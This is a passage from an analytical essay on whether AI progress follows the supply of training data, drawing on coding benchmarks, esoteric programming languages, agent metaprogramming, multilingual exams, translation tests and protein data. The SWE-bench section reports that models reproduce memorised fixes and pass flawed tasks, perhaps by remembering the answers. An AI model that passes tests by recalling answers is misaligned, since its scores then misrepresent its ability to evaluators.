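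If models reason this way, one good explanation of a method can help them solve an unlimited number of problems, and counting examples of a problem will understate how well a model can solve it. But Ruis and colleagues covered only simple mathematics and a small sample of the training data. They acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, though they consider this unlikely because the influential documents they found were so relevant. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) offers some experimental support for the idea that models can learn methods separately from facts. Pretraining on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, which differed depending on the algorithm.

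Frequency can still affect how well models follow procedures, however. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that models get worse at copying a token from earlier in a text when the token is rare, although the rule for copying is the same for every token. Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning models apply methods at all. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati suggests that they mostly perform "approximate retrieval", piecing together solutions from steps that resemble their training examples. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, discussing a famous open problem in mathematics that the company's model solved in May 2026, maintains that the model reasons as a person would. Because the problem was open, the model could not have retrieved a finished proof, but it could have assembled one from familiar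 steps.

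## Coding: the same problems in common and rare programming languages

At first, coding seems to fit the data-availability model better than any other domain. Programmers have published a vast amount of code, and AI has become good at writing it. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports 684,596 projects tagged as Python and 648,084 tagged as JavaScript on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The real totals are higher because many projects have no tag.

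But plentiful data and rapid progress can occur together without one causing the other. Sharma and Chopra ran a more informative test, giving models the same problems in Python and in languages that hardly anyone uses. The models did far worse in the rare languages, but a follow-up in June 2026 found that the best ones could close most of the gap when allowed to run their code.

### Scores rose faster than the supply of code

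The best-known record of progress in coding is SWE-bench, a set of tasks released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes from one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the original description of a problem and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Many tasks were unclear or unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which make up SWE-bench Verified.

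Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the best model of 2024 at about 60 per cent of the human baseline on this test, and the best of 2025 at close to 100 per cent. The record raw score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the six months to February 2026. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a score of 95.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June.

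Some of this improvement is memorization. The fixes were public before the benchmark existed, and OpenAI found that all three models it tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix after seeing only the task's ID. OpenAI's engineers also found about 82 tasks so flawed that even the best model or programmer would struggle to pass them, often because the tests check for details that the description omits. Fable 5 failed only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of these 82. It may have guessed the missing details or remembered them.

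SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI found much less memorization there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. Yet OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In the same audit, OpenAI judged about 30 per cent of the tasks to be broken. The best score is higher than the share of sound tasks, so the model must have passed some broken ones. A few of these have such lax tests that an incomplete fix passes.

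Growth in public code cannot account for the rise, even with a generous allowance for these flaws. GitHub opened in 2008, so models released in 2023 already had about 15 years of shared code to learn from. If that stock had doubled during those eight months, which is far more than anyone should expect, the data-dependent part of the loss would have fallen by only 19 per cent, based on the exponent that Luo and colleagues measured for code.

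The leading companies can also train on much the same public code, but their models perform differently. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 80.3 per cent for Fable 5, 69.2 per cent for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 and 58.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The top two were closer later in 2026, when Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores of 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 164 for GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index of software-engineering benchmarks, although Astra set a record in mathematics.

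### Turning old code into new practice

Most of what developers added after 2023 came from using existing code in a new way. A public project usually keeps a record of every change, and many changes come with tests. To build a task from one of these changes, a program restores the code to its earlier state and uses the description of the problem as the instruction. It then checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the corrected code. SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro consist of such tasks, and developers can make training tasks the same way, using the tests as the verifier for RL.

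These tasks combine natural and synthetic data. People wrote the code and tests for their own purposes, a program turned them into exercises, and the model generates the attempts. The number of recorded changes in a project limits how many tasks a program can extract from it, but a model can attempt each task many times, so the amount of practice can grow much faster than the amount of code.

Tasks constructed automatically can have faulty tests, however. Tests written to check one programmer's solution often reject other correct solutions, while lax tests reward unfinished work. OpenAI found both problems in benchmarks that had been checked far more carefully than a large training set is likely to be.

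This history partly supports the data-availability model. Coding was unusually ready for RL because programmers had already written so many tests. But a forecaster who measured only the quantity of code in 2023 would have had no reason to expect such rapid progress afterwards.

### Eighty problems in five rare languages

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems that a programmer could solve in any language, to separate the effect of data supply from that of problem difficulty. The 20 easiest include adding two integers and counting characters. The 20 hardest need standard algorithms, such as finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. A program counts as correct only if it passes all six tests for its problem.

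They set these problems in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages, designed as jokes or intellectual exercises. All five are Turing-complete, so they can express any algorithm that Python can. Python has between about 340 and 62,000 times as many tagged projects on GitHub as each of these five languages.

| Language | What a program consists of | Tagged projects | Most problems solved by any model, out of 80 |
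|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Ordinary code | 684,596 | 80 |
| Brainfuck | Eight commands that move along a strip of memory and change it | 2,028 | 5 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | Instructions on a grid, which the computer can follow in any direction | 86 | 9 |
| Unlambda | Combinations of a few basic functions | 25 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | Dialogue laid out like a play | 11 | 2 |

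The five models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all received the full documentation for each language. The best of them solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the highest score in the rare languages was 11 per cent, and no model solved any problem in those languages outside the easiest group.

Extra help made little difference. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The most effective method was to run the model's program, show the model the output and any errors, and allow up to five revisions. With this method, GPT-5.4 solved 9 of the 20 easiest problems in Befunge-98 and 5 in Brainfuck.

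GPT-5.4's mistakes differed between languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs were valid, but many did the wrong thing, for instance by moving one memory cell too far. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, between 70 and 100 per cent of its programs broke the language's rules and would not run.

No model wrote a single valid program in Whitespace, the extreme case. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models could produce the necessary spaces, tabs and line breaks, and told them to output nothing else. The models still added visible text, such as an English introduction or the marks that normally surround code in a chat.

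Sharma and Chopra suggest that models with a little exposure to a language learn its grammar but not how to express algorithms in it, while models with almost no exposure don't learn the grammar either. Their own counts of tagged projects fit this explanation poorly. They place Befunge-98 among the better-supplied languages and Whitespace among the worst-supplied, but Whitespace has more projects. Across the five rare languages, the rank correlation between the number of projects and the best score is only 0.1. Five languages are too few to establish a trend, and project counts are a crude measure of training data, but something besides scarcity clearly affects the scores.

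### Whether the languages are hard by design

An obvious possible explanation is that the languages themselves are difficult. Brainfuck would be laborious even for someone who had used it for years, because it has no named variables and no command for adding two numbers. When describing the benchmark's design, Sharma and Chopra say that strange syntax contributes more to the difficulty than scarcity of training data does. But they later argue that the main cause is probably scarcity, together with companies' lack of any reason to train models on these languages.

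To defend this view, they first cite AI's achievements in mathematics. They argue that if models can reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solve open research problems, difficulty alone should not push scores close to zero. But the Python results already show that the problems are easy for the models. The argument doesn't address whether the notation is hard, which remains in doubt.

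They also cite a test in which models had to recognize a certain type of mathematical function. Scores declined gradually as the functions became more deeply nested, whereas scores in the rare languages dropped abruptly to zero. However, the gradual decline was from about 1.0, a perfect score, to 0.2. A short algorithm can become thousands of dependent steps in Brainfuck, so a decline of that size arguably supports the objection.

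Sharma and Chopra's most relevant argument is that models remain accurate in Rust and other languages that are less common than Python but designed for practical work. This suggests that moderate scarcity does little harm, but it cannot separate the effects of extreme scarcity and bad notation, because the esoteric languages have both. They accept that proof would require a controlled experiment. Researchers could invent a small language with syntax of a chosen complexity and vary how much of it a model sees in training.

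### What changed when models could use tools

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same 80 problems to coding agents, which are models connected to software that lets them edit files and run programs. The agents worked through the problems in order, kept their files from one problem to the next and could test their programs any number of times. They could submit up to three solutions to each problem, and after each submission they received only the number of hidden tests it passed. The researchers left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly.

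The table gives the percentage of problems that each agent solved, with its score on SWE-bench Verified for comparison.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
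| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4. In the original study it averaged 5 per cent on these four languages with five rounds of feedback, but as an agent in the later study it solved 319 of 320 problems. Whitespace, on which every model in the original study had scored zero, became the easiest of the four languages. The supply of Whitespace code had not changed, so the earlier zeros were a poor guide to what the models could achieve.

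In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the required code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. They did this without being told to. On one of the easiest Brainfuck problems, Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. In the generator, the model could name memory cells and reuse working pieces of code, so it no longer had to track every position.

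Sharma and colleagues banned generators to find out how much they mattered. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Scores also dropped sharply on Befunge-98. But GPT-5.4 still solved many more Brainfuck problems than the 5 it had solved in the original study, so the freedom to test and revise probably helped even without generators.

These results favour the view that Brainfuck is hard by design. A model that didn't understand the language could not write a Python program that generates correct Brainfuck. That program mainly handles the bookkeeping, and with it GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as it had in Python. For the strongest models, then, unfamiliarity with the language was probably a smaller obstacle than the original 89-point gap suggested.

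Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents a written description of the successful strategy, which barely helped. They then gave the agents a library of Python code, taken mostly from Opus 4.6's work, that contained general tools for building Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs but no solutions to the problems. On Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 rose from 12 to 64, equal to Opus, and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 rose only from 4 to 7. Evidently, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could use good tools that they had failed to build themselves, while Haiku could not.

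Letting agents run more programs was not enough either. When the researchers varied the limit on test runs from three per problem to no limit, more runs helped Opus in both languages and Sonnet only in Befunge-98, while Haiku's scores stayed near zero. Opus also solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet, because it found a reusable method sooner.

### Less common languages in practical use

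Languages designed for real work are a fairer test of scarcity, because their notation is not an obstacle in itself. In a small comparison within the generator experiment, Sharma and colleagues had the two best agents write their Brainfuck generators in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python. GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems with Python, 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. Opus 4.6 solved 64, 63 and 55. Switching from Python to Rust, a less common language, did not change GPT-5.4's total but lowered Opus's by nine, though Rust's strict rules may have caused some of that drop.

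Commercial experience supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In its launch announcement, Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 completed a change across 50 million lines of Ruby in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. This is weaker evidence because Ruby, though less common than Python, is not rare, and because the report is an early customer's success story rather than a controlled test.

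Resemblance to a common language also seems to help. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested models on languages including Pyth and Minipy, both derived from Python. Researchers checked solutions that a model had written and added the correct ones to later prompts as examples, which raised accuracy from 17 to 31 per cent in Pyth and from 51 to 65 per cent in Minipy. *EsoLang-Bench* contrasts these results with its own in Brainfuck and four other languages, where examples added less than a point and a model cannot draw as directly on its knowledge of Python.

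In practice, the shortage of training data on private code may matter more than the shortage for rare languages. Companies have their own conventions and internal tools, which public data rarely cover. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested agents on ten tasks from companies' private code, and the best agent, Fable 5.1, succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time. That is less than half of Fable 5's score on SWE-bench Pro, but the two benchmarks' tasks differ in many ways besides whether the code is public. Some Real-SWE tasks involve billing or tax rules across several services, which would be difficult even in a familiar project.

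### Data, tools and transfer

The two studies support the level claim for models that have to write a program directly or with only a few corrections. They do not show how much of the gap comes from scarce data, because the languages that are rare in pretraining are also awkward to write and of no commercial interest, so developers have little reason to give models practice in them. Developers could choose to provide that practice without collecting more human-written code. Anyone with an interpreter, the program that runs code in a given language, could generate Brainfuck exercises and check the answers automatically.

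On these problems, the best agents did almost as well in languages with a few dozen or a few thousand public projects as models had done in Python, so the level claim largely fails for these agents. The precondition claim could still be true, because the models had probably seen some code in these languages, and nobody outside the companies can check how much. But the results show that a model does not need many examples from a domain if it can turn the work into something it already does well.

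This transfer differs from the kind Hernandez and colleagues measured between English and Python, because the model's parameters stay fixed and the agent uses its skill in Python while it works. The result still depends on plentiful Python data.

The method relies on Brainfuck having exact rules and on the agent being able to test an idea in seconds at almost no cost. The agent must also be able to invent and debug a strategy, and the models differed in this ability far more than ordinary coding tests would suggest. Kimi K2.5 scored within 3 points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but 76 points lower on the rare languages. Flaws in SWE-bench Verified and memorized answers may narrow the gap on that test, but plentiful training data may also let a weaker model keep up with a stronger one on familiar work.

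## Human languages: the same questions in languages with much and little text

Human languages are a cleaner test of the effect of scarce data than esoteric programming languages are. Children learn to speak Yoruba about as easily as English, and a question about photosynthesis has the same answer in both. In late 2024, one leading model scored about a third lower in Yoruba than in English on a broad exam. By November 2026, the best model scored 1.5 per cent lower in Yoruba. Translation has improved less, and models still do badly in the languages with the least text.

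### How much text each language has

Many developers take most of their web text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly downloads billions of pages. *Babel* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, lists each language's number of speakers and share of web text. English has 1.5 billion speakers and 43.4 per cent of the text, Hindi has 700 million speakers and 0.2 per cent, and Swahili has 100 million speakers and 0.008 per cent. Per speaker, English has about 100 times as much text as Hindi and 360 times as much as Swahili.

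Only a coarser measure is available for Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of recorded speech, uses a common 0-to-5 scale of digital resources, which places Hindi in class 4 and Swahili and Yoruba in class 2.

The shares are rough estimates. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) warn in *M-GATE* that language-detection software probably undercounts languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Where text is scarce, it can also come from a narrow range of sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages and 6.8 per cent of the Khmer pages in FineWeb-2, a multilingual web collection, to state media.

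Developers also favor some languages over others. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) notes that when developers give any Indian language special attention, it is Hindi. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, officially supported Hindi and no other Indian language. Good results in Hindi may therefore be partly due to deliberate effort as well as the supply of text.

### Exam scores from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.2

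In 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's scores on the MMLU exam in many languages, using machine-translated questions. For later models it hired professional translators, according to its system card for o1, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) has a better comparison, because it reports old and new models' scores on the same test. That test is ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, which OpenAI translated into five African languages with help from outside researchers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in English and two of the five, with error ratios calculated from them.

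| Model | English | Swahili | Yoruba | Swahili errors per English error | Yoruba errors per English error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.3 | 62.1 | 27.3 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 83.5 | 31.7 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 86.5 | 65.8 | 2.6 | 6.6 |

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the gap between English and Yoruba scores halved from 58 points to 29, but the ratio of their error rates stayed the same because errors halved in both languages. GPT-4's Yoruba score was not far above the roughly 25 per cent expected from guessing, so the gap for that model could hardly have been wider. The gap between English and Swahili grew by both measures.

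For later models, the longest record is Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page the company updates as it releases new models. It gives each model's score on a translated MMLU as a percentage of its English score.

| Model | Year | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 2024 | 89.3 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2025 | 94.2 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 76.4 |
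| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 96.7 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2026 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

Two changes in method make the scores harder to compare over time. From Sonnet 3.7 onwards the models reasoned before answering, which probably explains part of the jump in early 2025. The 2026 scores come from Global-MMLU, a version of the exam in 42 languages, while Anthropic tested the 2025 models on OpenAI's professional translations. Progress was also uneven within 2025. Sonnet 4 was slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 in Swahili and Yoruba, and Slator's *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance* reports that GPT-5 with reasoning was only marginally better than OpenAI's o3 in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. Still, a rise from 65 to 94 per cent of the English score in two years is too large for the change in translations to explain.

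Anthropic's page does not give the English scores, so calculating the error ratio requires assuming them. If Sonnet 3.5 v2 got 88 per cent in English, it got 57 per cent in Yoruba and made 3.6 times as many errors there as in English. For Sonnet 5.5, 93 per cent in English is a reasonable guess, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts Mythos 5's average on Global-MMLU at 93.2 per cent, and it gives a ratio of 1.9. It is fairly safe to conclude that the ratio fell in all three languages, because Sonnet 5.5 would have needed more than 97 per cent in English for the ratio to have stayed level in any of them.

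The ratio is less reliable for the very best models. If Fable 5.2 got 94 per cent in English, it got 92.6 per cent in Yoruba, and the ratio of its error rates is only 1.2. But MMLU contains some faulty questions, and a model will usually be marked wrong on these in every language. If faulty questions cost the model 5 points in both languages, its genuine errors were 1 per cent in English and 2.4 per cent in Yoruba, and the ratio is 2.4.

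These results count against the claim that the pace of progress follows the supply of training data, since the languages with the least text gained the most. New data may still have contributed to the gains. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much Yoruba text it added to its training data, or how much of that text a model wrote.

The level claim still holds, but mainly for weaker models. In November 2026, Anthropic's four current models achieved 96.6 to 99.4 per cent of their English scores in Hindi and 87.0 to 98.5 per cent in Yoruba. The cheapest model, Haiku 5.5, had the lowest score in both. If the more expensive models are larger, this fits the scaling-law prediction that larger models learn more from scarce data. The gap with English can also be wider on harder questions. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B, then a strong open model, scored 70.3 per cent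 in English and 40.1 per cent in Swahili.

### What translated exams leave out

A model that takes a multiple-choice exam in Swahili has to understand Swahili but never has to write it. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that models nearly always reason in English, whatever the language of the question. They also sorted one Qwen model's mistakes on translated competition mathematics by cause, and found that every mistake in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning rather than from misreading the question.

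They also compared three open models, each with and without reasoning. Across these six versions, scores on the translated mathematics test closely matched the ranking on a similar English test (a rank correlation of 0.94), but had almost no relation to how people rated the models' answers in seven languages (−0.09). Six versions are a small sample, and all seven languages have plenty of text. Even so, a rising score on a translated exam may largely reflect better reasoning, which the model applies in every language it can read.

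Translated exams also keep the subject matter of the originals. Parts of MMLU cover American history and law, which English-language websites discuss at length but a student in Lagos or Delhi has little reason to know. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of Indian culture and languages, which the company released partly because existing tests of other languages were inadequate. A model could score as well on MMLU in Hindi as in English and still know much less about India than about the United States.

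Round-trip translation tests writing more directly. A model translates an English sentence into another language, then translates its own version back into English, and judges compare the two English texts. The test requires no reference translation, and the judges need to know only English. Burkert and colleagues ran it on 53 models in 29 languages, using three other language models as judges. The judges' average ratings correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists.

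The supply of text matters a great deal to how well models handle a language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.88 for German, which makes up 6 per cent of Common Crawl, and 0.29 for Fijian, which makes up 0.0001 per cent. That is a gain of about 0.12 for each tenfold increase in text. Across all 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the language's share was 0.86. The relationship also held among Indo-European languages alone and among the rest, so it does not simply reflect distance from English. Udandarao and colleagues found the same log-linear pattern for images.

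The most notable exception is Maltese, which has about half a million speakers and 0.003 per cent of the crawl, yet scored around 0.74. Maltese is an official language of the European Union, and Burkert and colleagues suggest that curated parallel text, in which the same passage appears in two languages, makes up for its small presence on the web. A small amount of such text may therefore help far more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

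The gap in translation is narrowing, but slowly by one measure. Between the models of May 2024 and those of June 2026, the average score for the ten languages with the fewest resources rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the best-supplied group rose from 0.82 to 0.85, so the difference shrank from 0.49 to 0.34. However, the low-resource group still fell short of a perfect score by 3.3 times as much as the best-supplied group, down only slightly from 3.7 times. The best recent models reach about 0.74 in the low-resource group.

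*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports little change in scores for translation from English into Hindi and Swahili over the period when exam results rose sharply. It uses BLEU, which counts how many words and phrases match a human translation. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, the score went from 36.7 to 37.6 in Hindi and from 34.0 to 33.5 in Swahili. BLEU penalizes good translations that use different words, so the translations may have improved somewhat despite the flat scores.

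Models can also write fluently in a language without reliably detecting errors in it. Burkert and colleagues had linguists write sentences that depend on rules absent from English, such as the case that a Czech verb requires, and kept the ones that models misjudged most often. About half of the models did no better than chance at spotting the mistakes, although they did well on ordinary errors.

### How one language helps another

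Exam scores in Yoruba could rise quickly because a model doesn't have to learn chemistry again in each language. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes part of the mechanism. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same internal features for smallness and for opposites became active each time. Other features, specific to each language, then produced the word. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

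If knowledge is stored in a form that many languages share, a model needs only enough Yoruba text to connect Yoruba words to concepts it has already learned, mostly from English. That takes much less text than learning the concepts from Yoruba alone. Shared storage would also explain why comprehension has improved faster than writing, because writing requires word forms, idioms and grammar that a model cannot learn from English.

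*Beyond English* (2026) found that robot-control models built on mainly English vision-language models did little better with instructions in other languages than with no instructions at all. Models built on Alibaba's multilingual Qwen-VL did better. The ability to follow commands in another language came largely from the base model's earlier training.

Multilingual scaling laws put numbers on this help. In simplified form, they replace a language's own data in the loss formula with an effective amount:

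D′ = D + τ₁D₁ + τ₂D₂ + …

D is the amount of text in the target language, D₁ and D₂ are the amounts in other languages, and each τ is the value of a token in the corresponding language relative to a token in the target language. Suppose a model is trained on a billion tokens of Swahili and a trillion of English, and an English token is worth 0.01 of a Swahili token. The English text then adds the equivalent of 10 billion Swahili tokens. With the refitted exponent of 0.3658, increasing the data from 1 billion to 11 billion tokens cuts the data term by 58 per cent.

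*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on one language improves or worsens a model's performance in another, for 1,444 ordered pairs of languages. Languages that share a script or a family tend to help each other most. However, a model of fixed size has limited capacity, so adding languages can worsen its performance in each one. *ATLAS* estimates that supporting twice as many languages without loss of performance takes a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then needs only 83 per cent as much text as before, because text in the other languages makes up the difference.

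Anthropic's older scores show signs of the same pattern. Sonnet 3.5 v2 reached 94.0 per cent of its English score in Indonesian and 92.7 per cent in Japanese, although Japanese has about five times as much web text. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, which may help. The model did about as well in Arabic as in Japanese, although Arabic has roughly a ninth of the text. Once a language has a moderate amount of text, its exam scores seem to depend more on other things.

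### Attempts to do without natural text

Linguists have described many languages that have almost no text online, so a model might be taught one of these languages from its description instead. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tried this with Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian Papua, in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, usually called MTOB. They put material from a grammar book, a word list and a small set of translated sentences into the model's prompt and asked it to translate. On chrF, which measures overlapping character sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, the best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang to English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

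In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested whether the book's grammatical explanations or its translated example sentences helped models translate. Nearly all of the benefit came from the examples, and the results for Nepali and Guarani were much the same. A small conventional translation model trained on the translated examples did about as well as a language model given the whole book. The explanations were more useful for tasks directly about grammar.

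MTOB is therefore weaker evidence against the precondition claim than it first seemed. The model needed very little Kalamang, but the part that mattered was ordinary parallel data. The model also used what it had already learned about English and about languages in general.

Another approach is to generate the missing text by machine translation. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on English educational web pages machine-translated into nine other languages. It matched or beat open models such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on reasoning tests in those languages, though it was trained on about a tenth as much data. In *From LLM to NMT* (2024), researchers used Claude to generate translations between Yoruba and English, then trained a conventional translation system on them. This system matched or beat strong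 systems including Google Translate.

Both methods need a working translator, which is itself trained on natural text. The methods can transfer one model's ability in Yoruba to a cheaper model, or translate English pages into Swahili, but they cannot supply idioms or local facts that the translator never learned. Manufactured text would be most useful for languages like Fijian, but this limit also makes it least reliable for them.

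Speech recognition makes better use of small amounts of labelled data, because models can learn the sounds of speech from recordings without transcripts. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained *wav2vec 2.0* on 53,000 hours of untranscribed English, then on ten minutes of transcribed speech. It got 4.8 per cent of words wrong on clear recordings. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) extended this approach to more than 1,600 languages and got fewer than 10 per cent of characters wrong in 78 per cent of them. Users can add a language by giving the system a few transcribed recordings, although accuracy is lower than with full training.

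Deliberate collection can also make the supply of data more even across languages. *OpenBibleTTS* has 99 hours of aligned Bible readings in Hindi, 96 in Swahili and 90 in Yoruba, a much smaller gap than on the web. *WorldSpeech* (2026) has 1,006 hours of Swahili, compared with 392 in the largest earlier collection it lists.

### Puzzles in disguised languages

A model can score well in a little-used language by already knowing the language or by working out its rules during the test. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *LINGOLY-TOO*, using 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to infer the rules and apply them to new cases. The solver does not need to know the language, but a model that already knows it can skip the inference.

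To prevent this, the researchers replaced the letters of each language using rules that keep the puzzles solvable. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız*, depending on the vowel before it. Swapping vowels at random would destroy that pattern, so the rules have to preserve the relationships between vowels. Experts wrote separate rules for every puzzle, and two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that a sample of the altered puzzles could still be solved by the same steps.

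The best models answered about 59 per cent of the original questions correctly. On the disguised questions, the highest score was 48 per cent, by GPT-5. The best scores were therefore about four-fifths as high when the language was unrecognizable. Part of the loss may be unrelated to training data. In a trial with 172 people on six of the easier puzzles, the disguise lowered human scores by 5.7 points. Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same six puzzles, and models without reasoning lost more.

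Khouja and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the drop in scores. Disguising the text can split words into unusual tokens, but making a model read it one character at a time did not raise its scores. Memorized published answers did not explain the drop either, because a similar one appeared on five puzzles from 2025 that nobody had put online. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got about 7 per cent of the harder-to-guess answers right in the original spelling and about 1 per cent in the disguised one. For instance, it translated an English sentence into Welsh without using any examples.

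Familiarity helped most where the data-availability model predicts it would. Scores fell by 57 to 59 points on puzzles in Japanese, Finnish and Italian, and in the two hardest groups of puzzles, the drop was larger for languages with more speakers. But the number of speakers is a poor measure of the amount of text. Finnish, for example, has only 5.5 million speakers but nearly twice Hindi's share of the web.

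## Biology: accuracy on proteins and cells unlike the training data

Biologists know billions of protein sequences but have measured the shapes of only a small fraction of those proteins, and they have run even fewer experiments on how cells respond when a gene is switched off. This difference in data lets researchers test the data-availability model within a single science. AI models now predict the shapes of most single proteins well. They are much less accurate at predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein when the binding is unlike the examples in their training data, and it is unclear how much they improve on a simple average when predicting how cells respond.

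### How much data biology has

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Scientists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is expensive because they usually have to crystallize the protein and scatter X-rays off it, or freeze it and image it with an electron microscope. When Google DeepMind published its structure predictor AlphaFold 2 in 2021, scientists had measured the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, and there were at least 10,000 known sequences for every protein with a known structure.

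Much less data is available for more specific questions, such as how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Most drugs are ligands, small molecules that work by binding to a protein. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) uses a curated collection of 18,160 entries from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, for which the ligand's binding strength has also been measured. The archive is also uneven, because researchers have concentrated on proteins and types of molecule that are medically interesting or easy to work with.

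Genome data, by contrast, is abundant. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from more than 128,000 genomes. That is more than the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, although a letter of DNA carries far less information than a token of text.

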